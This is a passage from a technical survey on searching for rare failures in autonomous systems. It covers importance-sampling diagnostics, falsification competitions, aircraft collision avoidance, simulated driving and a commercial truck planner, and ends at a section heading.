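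Some of their examples suggest the guidance would be uneven. One attempt failed by 448.5 mm because the robot had put a juice carton in the basket and left the pudding where it was. The margin measures how far the pudding was from its goal, not how close the robot came to choosing the right object. Among successful attempts, the margin could guide a search towards careless placement but would give little warning of a mix-up. Recording a separate margin for each part of the rule helps somewhat. In a bowl-stacking task, π0.5 failed six times and the benchmark gave all six the same partial score. The separate margins showed that in one case the bowls were stacked but the arms had not returned to their starting position, and in another the arms had returned but the bowls had tipped over.

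Measuring a different quantity can also produce a graded score. Chan and colleagues distinguish two ways to define the failure of a network such as a power grid. The first depends only on whether certain points have lost their connection, so the result is yes or no. The second depends on how much the network can still deliver. The maximum flow between two points is zero exactly when no path connects them, so a tester who cares only about the connection can use the flow as a score without changing which cases count as failures.

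None of this works if the tester can't see the quantities behind the pass/fail result. SPECOLA reads exact positions from the simulator's internal state. Mensah and Kress-Gazit leave physical robots to future work because real sensors report at different times, with delays and errors. A company that sells access to a system may return only the system's final decision. The method of Moss and colleagues can use a detector's probability of failure when one is available, but a tester who receives only "runway" or "no runway" doesn't have that probability.

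Even full access does not help when the rule concerns a discrete event that nothing measurable leads up to, as with the agent that deletes data. A tester who knows something about the event can still score a step that must come before it, such as issuing a delete command. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* takes this approach, using a separate signal to guide the search and only the pass/fail rule to decide what counts as a failure. The signal must cover every important route to the failure, because the search will tend to miss the routes it leaves out.

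## How a search method is checked

A search on a new system returns some failures and perhaps an estimated failure probability, but the tester does not know which failures it missed. To judge the search method, researchers need a system whose failures or failure probability they already know, or at least a second method for comparison.

### Problems with a known answer

To check a search method, researchers can invent a problem. They write a formula that decides which disturbances cause a failure, choose an operating distribution, and calculate the true failure probability. They then run the search without giving it the formula. Moss and colleagues used three such problems, each with two variables. The failures fill two separate squares in one problem and three rounded regions in another. The third has a failure region shaped like that of their runway detector. Failures take up about a third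 of its input range, but the operating distribution is concentrated near the middle of one edge, far from nearly all the failures. Monte Carlo testing could not produce an estimate for this problem with 252,500 runs.

Invented test problems are usually simple, and the people who design them often design the search method too. A search that works on a problem with two variables may still fail in a realistic simulation with hundreds.

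For a realistic simulator, researchers can estimate a reference failure probability by brute force. Dietrich and colleagues ran 100 million plain simulations of a quadrotor and got a failure probability of about 0.0137. They compared two upper bounds, each based on one million runs and with a one-in-a-million chance of being too low. Importance sampling gave a bound of 0.0138, and plain testing gave 0.0143.

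A reference value based on $k$ observed failures has a relative error of roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$. The quadrotor reference comes from about 1.4 million failures, so its relative error is below 0.1 percent. Moss and colleagues also tested a simulated decision-making agent, using 100,000 plain runs as the reference. At a failure probability of 4.1 in 10,000, those runs give about 41 failures and a relative error of 16 percent. That is too large to rank two methods that are off by 5 and 10 percent. Researchers also use reference runs for trained agents and language models, but only where failures are common enough for plain testing to find them. The search method therefore goes unchecked on the rarest failures, where it is most needed. Comparison with a reference run also doesn't test whether the simulator behaves like the real vehicle.

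### What the usual measures can hide

The share of runs that fail is an incomplete check, because a search can raise it by finding one failure and repeating it with tiny changes. Moss and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on the two-square problem, with 90 runs each. The part that draws from predicted failure regions produced failures in 71 percent of its runs, but its estimate of the failure probability was off by 22 percent. The part that only explores uncertain regions produced failures in 4 percent of its runs, and its estimate was off by 4 percent. The full method had the smallest error, 3.6 percent, with failures in 30 percent of its runs.

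The share of search runs that fail is not a failure probability, because the search does not draw its runs from the operating distribution. In the runway detector search, 571 of 999 runs (57 percent) failed, while the estimated failure probability was 0.58 percent.

A tester can change the share of runs that fail without changing the system. For the sensor that fails when its error exceeds 4.75, 50 percent of runs fail if the proposal distribution is centred at 4.75, and 89 percent fail if it is centred at 6. The failure probability is one in a million in both cases. The second proposal gives a worse estimate of that probability, with a relative error of 11 percent after 1,000 runs instead of 7 percent, because many of its runs have errors so large that they almost never occur.

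For most-likely failure analysis, researchers report the highest operating density among the failures found:

$$L^\ast = \max_{i:\; c(x_i) \le \tau} f(x_i).$$

The density of the most likely failure a search finds is only a lower bound on the density of the true most likely failure. It also depends on units, since measuring the distance to a runway in kilometres instead of nautical miles divides the density by 1.852. It is therefore useful only for comparing methods on the same problem. It also doesn't reflect the size of the failure region, even though a tiny region at a likely point can contribute less to the failure probability than a large region at less likely points.

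When researchers know the true probability $p$, they can calculate the actual relative error of an estimate $\hat p$, which is $|\hat p - p|/p$. This measure gives too little weight to underestimates. An estimate a thousand times too low has an error of 99.9 percent, slightly less than the 100 percent error of an estimate twice the true value, even though the underestimate is much more dangerous.

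Counting the error in orders of magnitude avoids this. Researchers repeat the whole estimate many times and find the smallest $E$ for which 95 percent of the repetitions satisfy

$$\left|\log_{10}\frac{\hat p}{p}\right| \le E.$$

If $E = 1$, 95 percent of the estimates lie between a tenth of the true value and ten times that value. $E$ doesn't show whether the estimates are mostly too high or too low. It also leaves out the worst 5 percent, so a method that returns zero in one repetition out of 25 can still have a small $E$. Calculating $E$ takes many repetitions, but Moss and colleagues ran their comparisons on the invented problems only three times.

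Coverage measures how thoroughly a search has explored the input space. Corso and colleagues treat sufficient coverage as a reason to stop when a search has found no failures. One version lays a grid of $N$ points over the space with spacing $\delta$, and finds the distance $d_j$ from each grid point to the nearest tested disturbance:

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\min(d_j, \delta)}{\delta}.$$

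Coverage is 1 if the tester has run every grid point and 0 if no test came within $\delta$ of any of them. It weights every part of the space equally, however unlikely. On the problem with the far-off operating distribution, an evenly spaced set of tests had the best coverage of the five methods that Moss and colleagues compared, 0.77. The model fitted to those tests classified 99.3 percent of the space correctly, but its estimate of the failure probability was off by 58 percent. Their own search had the worst coverage, 0.64, but its estimate was off by 0.7 percent. Coverage also becomes impractical in many dimensions, because a grid with ten points along each of 96 dimensions has $10^{96}$ points.

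Counting distinct failure modes shows when a search keeps finding the same failure. But someone has to decide whether two failures belong to the same mode. Two crashes from the same side at 40 and 45 km/h, for example, may count as one mode or two. Outside invented problems, nobody knows how many modes exist, either.

### A stable estimate that is half the truth

Importance sampling has a built-in diagnostic, the effective sample size. With $w_i$ as the weights of the failing runs, it is

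$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}, \qquad \text{and the estimated relative error is} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{eff}}} - \frac{1}{n}}.$$

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) proves, for a system with two failure modes, that a high value can be falsely reassuring.

Suppose the sensor now fails when its error is above 4.75 or below −4.75. Each failure mode has a probability of 1.02 in a million, so the true failure probability is 2.03 in a million. The tester knows only about large positive errors and draws 1,000 runs from a normal distribution centred at 4.75. About 500 of them fail, all on the positive side. The estimate is about 1.02 in a million, with an effective sample size of about 157 and an estimated relative error of 7 percent. Repeating the experiment gives nearly the same answer, so the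 estimate appears reliable even though it is about half the true value.

The table compares this with a better proposal, which draws half the runs from around 4.75 and half from around −4.75.

| Measure, for 1,000 runs | Proposal on one side | Proposal on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that fail | 50% | 50% |
| Effective sample size | 157 | 157 |
| Estimated relative error | 7% | 7% |
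| Typical estimate, in a million | 1.02 | 2.03 |
| Failure modes found | 1 | 2 |
| Orders of magnitude that 95% of estimates stay within | 0.35 | 0.06 |

The first three measures are identical for the two proposals because they depend only on the runs each proposal produced. The last one differs, but calculating it requires the true probability.

The one-sided estimate is still right on average, but only because about once in $10^{18}$ experiments a run would land below −4.75 and raise the estimated probability to about 500 billion. In practice, the failure region appears smaller than it is, as *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) describes.

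*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* offers a remedy for systems in which making a failing disturbance more extreme never makes it safe. Each passing run shows that all milder disturbances in the same direction are also safe. The tester counts everything else as a possible failure and estimates an upper bound on the failure probability. In the example, a tester with no runs on the negative side would count that whole side as possible failures, so the bound would be about one half and the gap in testing would be obvious. The method needs only pass/fail outcomes, but it relies on a strong assumption that a fault confined to a narrow band of mild errors would violate.

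### The yearly falsification competition

Shared benchmarks make it harder for researchers to pick problems that suit their own method. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that verify and test physical systems controlled by software, has included falsification since 2017. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest results, from eight tools. The systems include an automatic transmission, an engine's fuel controller, a line of five cars, an F-16, a steam condenser and a pacemaker. For each system, the tools search for inputs that break rules written in temporal logic, such as "the car stays below a speed of 120 for the first 20 seconds".

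Each tool had ten trials per rule and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The organisers checked the submitted inputs with separate software, which caught some real discrepancies and a few artefacts. In one artefact, the checker rejected throttle values just under a limit of 61.2 degrees because the results file had rounded them up to 61.2.

The organisers also report results for uniform random search, which draws inputs evenly from the allowed range. The version of the contest with a fixed input format had 24 rules, excluding those for five artificial models. Random search broke 15 of them in all ten trials and four more in some trials. It needed 1.5 simulations on average to break one rule about changing gear. Most of these benchmarks therefore can't show whether a tool would find a one-in-a-million failure.

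Random search never broke the other five rules. That makes 15,000 runs without a failure for each, so by the rule of three, failing inputs make up less than about one in 5,000 of the allowed range. Guided search had a clear advantage on four of them:

- **Speed below 120:** a reinforcement-learning tool, CRLFal, succeeded in all ten trials with 31 simulations on average. GLLMPro, which asks the language model GPT-5 for inputs, succeeded with its first simulation every time.
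- **Two fuel-controller rules:** at least two tools broke each rule in all ten trials.
- **A spacing rule for the five cars:** the best two tools succeeded in eight trials out of ten.

No tool broke the fifth rule, about pressure in the steam condenser.

GLLMPro's result probably depends as much on background information about cars as on its search method. Its prompts include the rule and the original input names, and a language model can use names like "throttle" and "brake" to predict that full throttle makes a car go fast. This is a legitimate advantage in practice, but it may not apply to a system whose inputs have unfamiliar names or effects.

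Guided search did not always beat random search. For a transmission rule that limits speed in the first eight seconds if the engine turns slowly, random search succeeded in all ten trials, while four of the seven tools with results succeeded in four to nine. However, one of those four had 1,500 simulations in total for all ten transmission rules.

The averages can also mislead because they leave out unsuccessful trials. For a rule that keeps all five cars apart, the tool ATheNA took 47 simulations on average and random search took 397, but ATheNA succeeded in only three of ten trials and random search in six. Counting 1,500 simulations for each unsuccessful trial, ATheNA used about 3,550 simulations per success and random search about 1,400. Ten trials per method is also a small sample. If two equally good methods succeed in 16 of 20 trials between them, a split as uneven as ten to six happens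 by chance about 9 percent of the time.

The input format also affects the results. For a rule about first gear, random search succeeded in one of ten trials when participants could choose the format. It succeeded in all ten, with about 20 simulations each, when the organisers fixed the format. Khandait and colleagues do not declare a winner.

### Competitions for self-driving software

A separate series of competitions compares tools for testing self-driving cars. In *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023), six tools tried to make two driving agents fail. Biagiola and Klikovits (2024), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, report on three tools that tried to make two agents drive out of bounds. Both competitions scored tools on their success in causing failures and on how varied those failures were, so a tool could not do well by repeating one failure.

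More recent competitions have asked tools to make better use of existing tests instead of generating new ones. Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues (2025), in *ICST Tool Competition 2025*, set the task of selecting which simulated tests to run. Aryan, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*, asked tools to put tests in order so that failures come early. They drew the tests from 32,580 that had already been run, so they could score an order without new simulations. If $m$ of $n$ tests fail and $r_i$ is the position of the $i$-th failing test, the score is

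$$1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^m r_i}{n\,m} + \frac{1}{2n}.$$

A random order scores 0.5 on average. A perfect order scores $1 - m/(2n)$ when $m$ of the $n$ tests fail, so a score of 0.79 is nearly perfect if 40 percent of the tests fail but well short of perfect if 5 percent do.

Only one tool, ITEP4SDC, entered. It scored 0.79 on average, against 0.50 for random ordering, and cut the average simulation time before the first failure by more than 60 percent. But it produced an order for 5,941 sets of tests and failed on 35,659, and these averages cover only the sets on which it worked. If a user used random order whenever the tool failed, the average score would be about 0.54.

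### Random search at equal cost

Random search is a good baseline because it has no settings to tune and needs no risk function. A guided method that can't beat it with the same amount of computation has gained nothing from its guidance. The comparison is fair only if failures are counted the same way for both methods.

An earlier study had reported that MORLOT, a reinforcement-learning tester, outperformed random search. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* and found that it did not. MORLOT controls a car in front, a pedestrian and the weather, and tries to make a simulated self-driving car break six requirements. The repeated experiment used three routes, with 20 four-hour runs for each method.

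A setting in the published code changed how the program detected collisions. By default, the program counted a collision only when the calculated distance between two objects reached zero. The alternative was to use the simulator's collision sensors. These often registered a collision while the calculated distance was still slightly above zero, so the default missed many of the collisions that random search produced. The default did not affect MORLOT in this way, because MORLOT's code set the distance to the threshold when a collision occurred.

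On the left-turn route, random search caused 5.5 violations on average with the default setting and 15.35 with the sensors, compared with 16.35 for MORLOT. The other two routes showed the same pattern, and with the sensors on, the two methods did not differ significantly in how many requirements they broke.

Giamattei and colleagues then redesigned the tester. They gave it a single objective, removed parts of the reward that conflicted or gave no useful feedback, and replaced its lookup table with a neural network that could handle continuous measurements. This version significantly outperformed random search. The original result was wrong about MORLOT, but reinforcement learning can still help when the reward is well designed.

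Search methods can be compared over equal time or over an equal number of simulations. Giamattei and colleagues gave each method four hours, including the time spent choosing its next test. ARCH-COMP counts only simulations, so it leaves out GLLMPro's calls to a language model and its rejected proposals. For Part-X, another method in the competition, simulation took between 39 and 96 percent of the total computing time, depending on the system and the rule. With a fast simulator, random search could use the remaining time for many more runs.

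The cost should also include the runs used for training. If training takes $T$ runs and the trained search then needs $b$ runs per failure, finding $k$ failures costs $T + bk$ runs, compared with about $k/p$ for Monte Carlo testing. The trained search is cheaper only when

$$k > \frac{T}{1/p - b}.$$

The flow model of Kruse and colleagues took 100,000 simulations to train for a simple robot. Suppose a search needs the same number for training and then finds a failure every two runs. If one ordinary run in 1,000 fails, the search needs fewer total runs than ordinary simulation only after about 100 failures. If one in a million fails, it needs fewer even to find the first failure. Reporting only the runs after training would make the search look equally worthwhile in both cases.

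Tuning is harder to account for, because researchers rarely report their tuning runs. In ARCH-COMP, the ATheNA team reverse-engineered the system and then wrote a separate scoring function for each rule. The team behind another tool, FlexiFal, used trial and error to find the smallest initial data set that still led to a failure. The simulations used on unsuccessful settings do not appear in the results. This kind of tuning also requires a failure to find. On a new system, a tester whose search finds nothing can't tell whether the settings are wrong or the system is safe.

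## Simulation experiments with graded scores: aircraft, cars and trucks

Most experiments with graded scores compare a guided search with random testing. This can show that the search as a whole helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from the score.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Large aircraft carry a system that tracks nearby traffic and tells the pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens. The system used worldwide is TCAS, and the US Federal Aviation Administration created ACAS X to replace it. In one set of 75 million randomly simulated encounters, MIT Lincoln Laboratory found 436 near mid-air collisions per million encounters with TCAS and 363 with ACAS X. Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing to find out how the remaining failures happen. They tested prototypes of ACAS X before the standards body RTCA accepted the system in 2018.

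Each search started from one encounter. The two-aircraft encounters came from a statistical model of radar recordings of US airspace. For the three-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues placed the aircraft on a circle, all heading towards its centre. The adversary chose how the pilots flew. Once ACAS X issued an instruction, the pilots obeyed it exactly, after a delay of five seconds for a first instruction and three seconds for later ones. The sensors made no errors. The score was the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. Koren and colleagues later described the reward in this application as lacking guidance of this kind, but Lee and colleagues' own account includes the distance in the reward.

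The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 simulated runs per encounter, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, using 1,000 runs per encounter. For the other encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near mid-air collision was impossible from that starting point or the search had missed it.

The 18 percent is not a failure rate, because the adversary chose the manoeuvres and the starting positions already favoured a close encounter. It also doesn't show how much the search gained over random testing. The 100 searches used 200,000 runs in total, and that many random encounters would produce about 35 near mid-air collisions at the rate Lincoln Laboratory measured for ACAS X with the same encounter model, 174 in a million. This comparison is rough, since the two simulations used different versions of ACAS X and may have differed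 in other ways. Unlike random testing, the search was also meant to find the most likely failure from each starting point.

Most of the failures had several causes. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded. The aircraft told to climb was by then the lower one, so it climbed towards the other. Other failures happened only when a pilot at first did the opposite of the instruction, or swooped suddenly towards passing traffic. Lee and colleagues considered such swoops even rarer than their model predicted, because real pilots get an early traffic alert that the simulator did not include.

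The most useful failure involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. The system then gave them the same climb rate, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. The case is good evidence that the search can find real faults, but not that it finds faults experts have overlooked.

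Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which one system fails and the other does not. They ran 2,700 searches in each direction and kept the ten best runs from each search. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of these runs, which came from 10 starting points, and TCAS alone failed in 39, from 22 starting points. Starting points are the better count because runs from the same one can be nearly identical, and TCAS had more than twice as many. Some of the ACAS X failures came from a deliberate trade-off. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary warnings, which leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

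Researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to flight management systems, self-driving cars and language models, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025).

### A simulated highway

O'Kelly and colleagues tried to measure a failure probability, which allows a stricter check. They simulated six vehicles on about 2 km of Interstate 80 in California. Five imitated human drivers in recorded traffic, and the sixth, the system under test, was a neural network that drove using laser range measurements. The disturbance included every vehicle's starting position, heading and speed, and 404 numbers that set the driving style of the other five. The score was the lowest TTC in the run.

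O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to learn a proposal distribution over 100 rounds of 5,000 runs each. They then drew 100,000 runs from it to estimate how often TTC falls to or below a given threshold. The table compares the results with random testing, in dangerous runs per million, with standard errors.

| TTC threshold | 1.3 million random runs | 100,000 random runs | 100,000 cross-entropy runs |
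|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 31.6 | 66.1 ± 15 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

At the strictest threshold, only two of 100,000 random runs were dangerous. Random testing would need about 250,000 runs to match the precision of the cross-entropy estimate, but learning the proposal had already taken 500,000. If O'Kelly and colleagues had used all 600,000 runs for random testing, the standard error would have been about 5, compared with 8.9 for the cross-entropy estimate. The method would therefore save runs only if the tester drew several hundred thousand more from the same proposal.

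The advantage also depends on the threshold. O'Kelly and colleagues trained the proposal for a threshold of 0.14 seconds, and by 0.20 seconds its estimate is no more precise than random testing's. At 0.19 seconds, the cross-entropy estimate is about 19 percent below the one from 1.3 million random runs, a gap of two and a half standard errors. The gap could be due to chance, but it could also arise because the proposal rarely produces some kinds of dangerous run.

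A second experiment used a system that steered from camera images, which made the simulation about 15 times slower. This time learning the proposal took only 20,000 runs. At a threshold of 0.22 seconds, 50,000 cross-entropy runs gave an estimate of 59 ± 18 in a million, and 50,000 random runs gave 113 ± 46. Random testing would need about six times as many runs to reach the same standard error, so the cross-entropy method needs far fewer runs even with training included.

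The cross-entropy estimates were 33 to 56 percent lower than those from random testing at all four thresholds. O'Kelly and colleagues describe their estimates as better calibrated because they vary less. But an estimate can also vary little because the proposal misses some of the failures, as in the example of the sensor with two failure modes. Only a much longer random test could show which estimates are more accurate, and they report none for this system.

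Their choice of score also affected which failures they found. They measured TTC from the centre of the tested car to the edge of the other vehicle. At impact, that distance is about two metres in a nose-to-tail collision but only about one metre in a sideswipe. Sideswipes therefore tended to get lower scores and were frequent among the runs that counted as most dangerous.

The score did not separate crashes from near misses either. O'Kelly and colleagues published videos of one run that crashed with a minimum TTC of 0.56 seconds and another that reached 0.23 seconds without crashing. The table therefore gives probabilities of a very low TTC, and even the highest threshold, 0.20 seconds, leaves out some crashes. Stopping each run at contact and giving every crash a score of zero would have separated the two.

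Some of the same researchers later turned to Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores failures through small random steps, as splitting does. Norden and colleagues (2019) tested OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, and Sinha and colleagues (2020) developed neural bridge sampling. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, which proposes a competing method, argues that these approaches generally work only with few dimensions. With more dimensions, they may need expert knowledge of the problem or a system whose output the tester can differentiate, which rules out a black box.

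A driving test can also work without a graded score if failures are common enough to collect. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, trained a neural network on runs labelled only as safe or dangerous. They then centred their proposal distribution on the most likely points in the region the network classified as dangerous. Their experiments included a cut-in scenario, and they report needing up to 43 times fewer samples than random testing to reach a relative error of 10 percent.

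### A commercial trucking planner

Research systems like these fail fairly often, and a commercial one should be harder to break. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. Torc Robotics, which develops such trucks, supported the work and employs three of the nine authors.

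The scenario was a motorway cut-in, in which another vehicle moves into the truck's lane. The disturbance was an error in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position, with a new error at every time step. The score was the smallest distance between the two vehicles during the run. Warner and colleagues compared random testing, adaptive stress testing (AST) and diffusion-based sampling.

| | Random testing | AST | Diffusion sampling |
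|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Evaluation runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Evaluation runs with a collision | 0 | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability of the errors | not comparable | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Computing cost per collision | no collisions | $0.02 | $0.52 |

Both searches clearly beat random testing, even counting their training runs. AST had collisions in 87.7 percent of its training runs. The planner was much more robust than the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula researchers often use to simulate drivers. The Intelligent Driver Model failed in 40.1 percent of random runs.

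AST's success depended on its settings. Before the main experiment, Warner and colleagues tried 15 combinations with 300 training runs each, or about 4,500 runs in total. With two of the four learning rates they tried, the share of collisions was only 3 percent. A tester who started with one of those settings on a new system might conclude that it was hard to break.

The tuning runs also provide rare evidence of how much the graded score mattered. For a run without a collision, the adversary's penalty was a fixed amount plus a multiple of the smallest distance. Raising that multiple from 100 to 5,000 increased the share of collisions only from 93 to 98 percent. Changing the fixed amount, which depends only on pass or fail, made a bigger difference. The share of collisions was 45 percent with a fixed amount of 500 and 96 percent with 10,000, though it did not rise steadily in between. Warner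 and colleagues never set the multiple to zero, so a small amount of guidance from distance may still have been essential.

#### The noise model

AST produced far more collisions, but the errors it chose were far less likely. The log-probabilities in the table are summed over every time step up to the collision, so differences at each step add up. The gap of about 1,380 means that AST's errors typically had a probability density about $10^{599}$ times lower than those from diffusion sampling. The diffusion model's errors were about as likely as those in the random runs.

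Both figures depend on a noise model that Warner and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic. Measuring the real errors of a truck's sensors is expensive, and the result would apply only to those sensors, so they started from a requirement for sensor accuracy. In the direction of travel, the error has a standard deviation of 1 m plus 2 percent of the distance to the other vehicle, which is 2 m for a vehicle 50 m ahead. Sensors that meet the requirement have errors no larger than this, so the truck should be at least as safe with them as in the simulation.

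That argument covers the size of the errors but not how long they last. The noise model draws a fresh error at each time step, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. Real sensors can be wrong in the same direction for several seconds, for example because of poor calibration. In this experiment, a collision required errors with a leftward bias. Under the noise model, a long run of such errors is extremely unlikely, but a badly calibrated sensor could easily produce one, even if each error were small.

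The 94.6 and 3.1 percent figures do not estimate risk on the road, because both searches had learned to produce dangerous errors and Warner and colleagues did not reweight the results. Only the random runs followed the noise model, and none of the 2,000 ended in a collision. By the rule of three, that puts the probability of a collision below 0.15 percent for this cut-in with these errors. To estimate road risk from that, a tester would need to know how often trucks meet such cut-ins and what errors their sensors really make.

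#### Unavoidable collisions

Diffusion sampling caused nine collisions in its 300 evaluation runs. Warner and colleagues judged four unavoidable because the required deceleration exceeded 7 m/s², more than the truck's brakes can deliver. They attributed the other five to the planner.

This test depends on when the required deceleration is calculated. As a truck closes in on a vehicle ahead, the gap shrinks and the braking needed rises steeply, even if gentle braking would have been enough a few seconds earlier. Required deceleration passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, whereas TTC fell below 1.5 seconds at 2.24 seconds before impact. A high value shortly before a crash shows that it was too late to brake by then, but doesn't show that the crash was already unavoidable earlier. A fairer test would calculate the required braking when the other vehicle starts to cut in.

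It is also debatable whether the other five were the planner's fault, since it was reacting to a false position. An engineer might fix these failures by improving the sensors, filtering out sudden jumps in position, or making the truck keep a larger gap.

#### Patterns in the failures

Warner and colleagues also looked for common patterns in 300 AST failures. They used *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which data varies most, and then grouped the results. The errors in the direction of travel fell into three groups. Replaying each group's typical error sequence caused a collision in every scenario they tried, so an engineer can study these three sequences instead of all 300.

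The adversary also generalised to slightly different situations. When Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in 5 m closer or farther away, it caused a collision in all 100 runs at each distance. But the three sequences summarise only the failures AST found, which were much alike. In these sequences, AST also pushed the perceived position to the right before pushing it to the left, although only the leftward error was needed for the collision.

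### When a system passes the harder test

Testers often assume that a system that handles a dangerous situation will also handle a milder version of it. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* tested this assumption on eight openly available driving systems. Four had separate modules for tasks such as perception and planning, and four used a neural network for the whole driving task.

In a typical test, the car must merge into a main road. Another vehicle is approaching on that road at the speed limit, and a third is stopped beyond the merge point. Moving either vehicle farther away makes the test easier, because any way of driving that was safe before is still safe. The researchers varied both distances for merges, lane changes and two kinds of intersection.

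Five of the eight systems failed some tests after passing harder ones. These failures made up 1.7 to 7.3 percent of the tests for the scenarios where they occurred. All four neural-network systems had them, but Apollo was the only modular system that did.

A far more common failure was trying to go first without enough time, which often happened near the point where waiting stops being the only safe choice. At intersections with yield signs, seven of the eight systems failed this way in 47.5 to 71.5 percent of tests. Looking for failures in difficult situations is therefore still a good strategy for these systems, but passing the most difficult tests does not show that a system is safe in easier ones.

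The difficulty of a test is known before the system drives, whereas a risk function scores what happened in the run. Suppose a car merges safely when the approaching vehicle is 30 m away but hits it when it is 50 m away. A tester who runs only the hardest tests, those with the shortest distances, never finds this failure. A search that scores each run by its smallest gap can find it, but only if it tries a distance near 50 m. If the car merges at 30 m with little room to spare, that run gets a low score, so the search favours short distances and misses the failure at 50 m unless it also tries tests that look safe.

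The researchers found a second inconsistency. A driving system that can stop safely from one point in a manoeuvre should also stop safely when started from a later point. Seven of the eight systems did not brake this consistently. Apollo needed 26 m more to stop from 27.5 m/s when it started at that speed than when it had slowed to that speed from 30 m/s. None of the eight was consistent when accelerating. In one case, the Carla system crossed an intersection safely, but when the researchers restarted it from a state it had passed through on the way, it accelerated less and hit another vehicle.

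Some searches save a simulation partway through a run and continue from that point with different disturbances. The system may behave differently after such a restart, so a failure found this way may not occur in a complete run. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by replaying each run from the beginning with the same random seeds.

### Keeping the scenarios valid

A search that rewards collisions can succeed by making other road users drive into the system under test. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* collects several counts of such collisions. A manual analysis of the tool AV-Fuzzer attributed 151 of 192 accidents to other vehicles. For the tool DriveFuzz, the figure was 10 of 31. In a method that placed vehicles at random and kept their speed constant, other vehicles were responsible for all 1,109 accidents.

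One way to avoid this is to start from ordinary runs and change them only slightly. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that does this in the CARLA driving simulator. Foresee takes a run without a failure and predicts the paths of the car and other road users to find moments when they nearly collided. It then cuts out a short section around each moment, replaces the nearest vehicle with a different model or changes its steering, and runs the section again.

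The evaluation covered 34,416 simulations. Foresee found 128.7 percent more failures than the same procedure with randomly chosen moments, and 38.1 percent more than SelfOracle, an existing failure predictor. The comparison with random moments is direct evidence that near misses indicate where failures are, because only the choice of moment differs. However, Foresee restarts from the middle of a run, so the restart itself could cause some of the failures.

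The tool's check for realism is fairly weak. Naziri and Stocco consider the changes valid because they stay within the simulator's limits and because new vehicles do not overlap with others at the start. But the tool draws the steering angle at random from the full range that the simulator accepts, which can produce a sudden swerve into the tested car that no driver could avoid.

Another option is to build validity into the reward. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies adaptive stress testing to a ship's collision-avoidance system. The adversary controls several other ships and earns a reward for approaching the tested ship, but loses some of it for abrupt changes of course.

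Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, use a stricter rule for cars on a two-lane motorway. A collision does not count if the other car cut in or braked when it was too close, or if it accelerated into the tested car from behind. With a lead car at speed $v_l$ and a following car at speed $v_f$, in metres per second, the safe distance in metres is

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2 \times 5} + 0.2\,v_f + 5.$$

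The first term is the extra distance the following car needs to stop if both cars brake at 5 m/s². The second allows for a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, and the third is a fixed margin of 5 m. If the tested car drives at 25 m/s and another car cuts in at 20 m/s, the safe distance is 22.5 + 5 + 5 = 32.5 m. A collision after a cut-in 20 m ahead would therefore be invalid.

The adversary receives a graded reward for getting closer than the safe distance, a large bonus for a valid collision and a penalty for an invalid one. After training, Dynasto uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose different starting positions and speeds, and replays the adversary's successful manoeuvres from them.

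Humeniuk and colleagues compared the methods on two driving controllers in a simple two-dimensional simulator, giving each method the same budget and at least ten repetitions. An earlier reinforcement-learning adversary, which earned the same reward for any collision, found fewer valid failures than an evolutionary algorithm that planned every manoeuvre in advance. With the new reward, reinforcement learning did better than the evolutionary algorithm. Also searching over starting conditions increased the number of valid failures by another 60 to 70 percent. For each controller, the roughly 200 distinct failures fell into about 12 patterns.

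Even this rule allows some harsh tests. When both cars drive at 25 m/s, the safe distance is only 10 m, or 0.4 seconds of driving. If a car cuts in at that distance and brakes hard, the tested car has just enough room to stop if it reacts within 0.2 seconds. Whether such a failure counts as a fault depends on how quickly the system is supposed to react, so testers need to choose a reaction time that matches the system's requirements.

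## Experiments with pass/fail outcomes: trained agents, vision systems and robots

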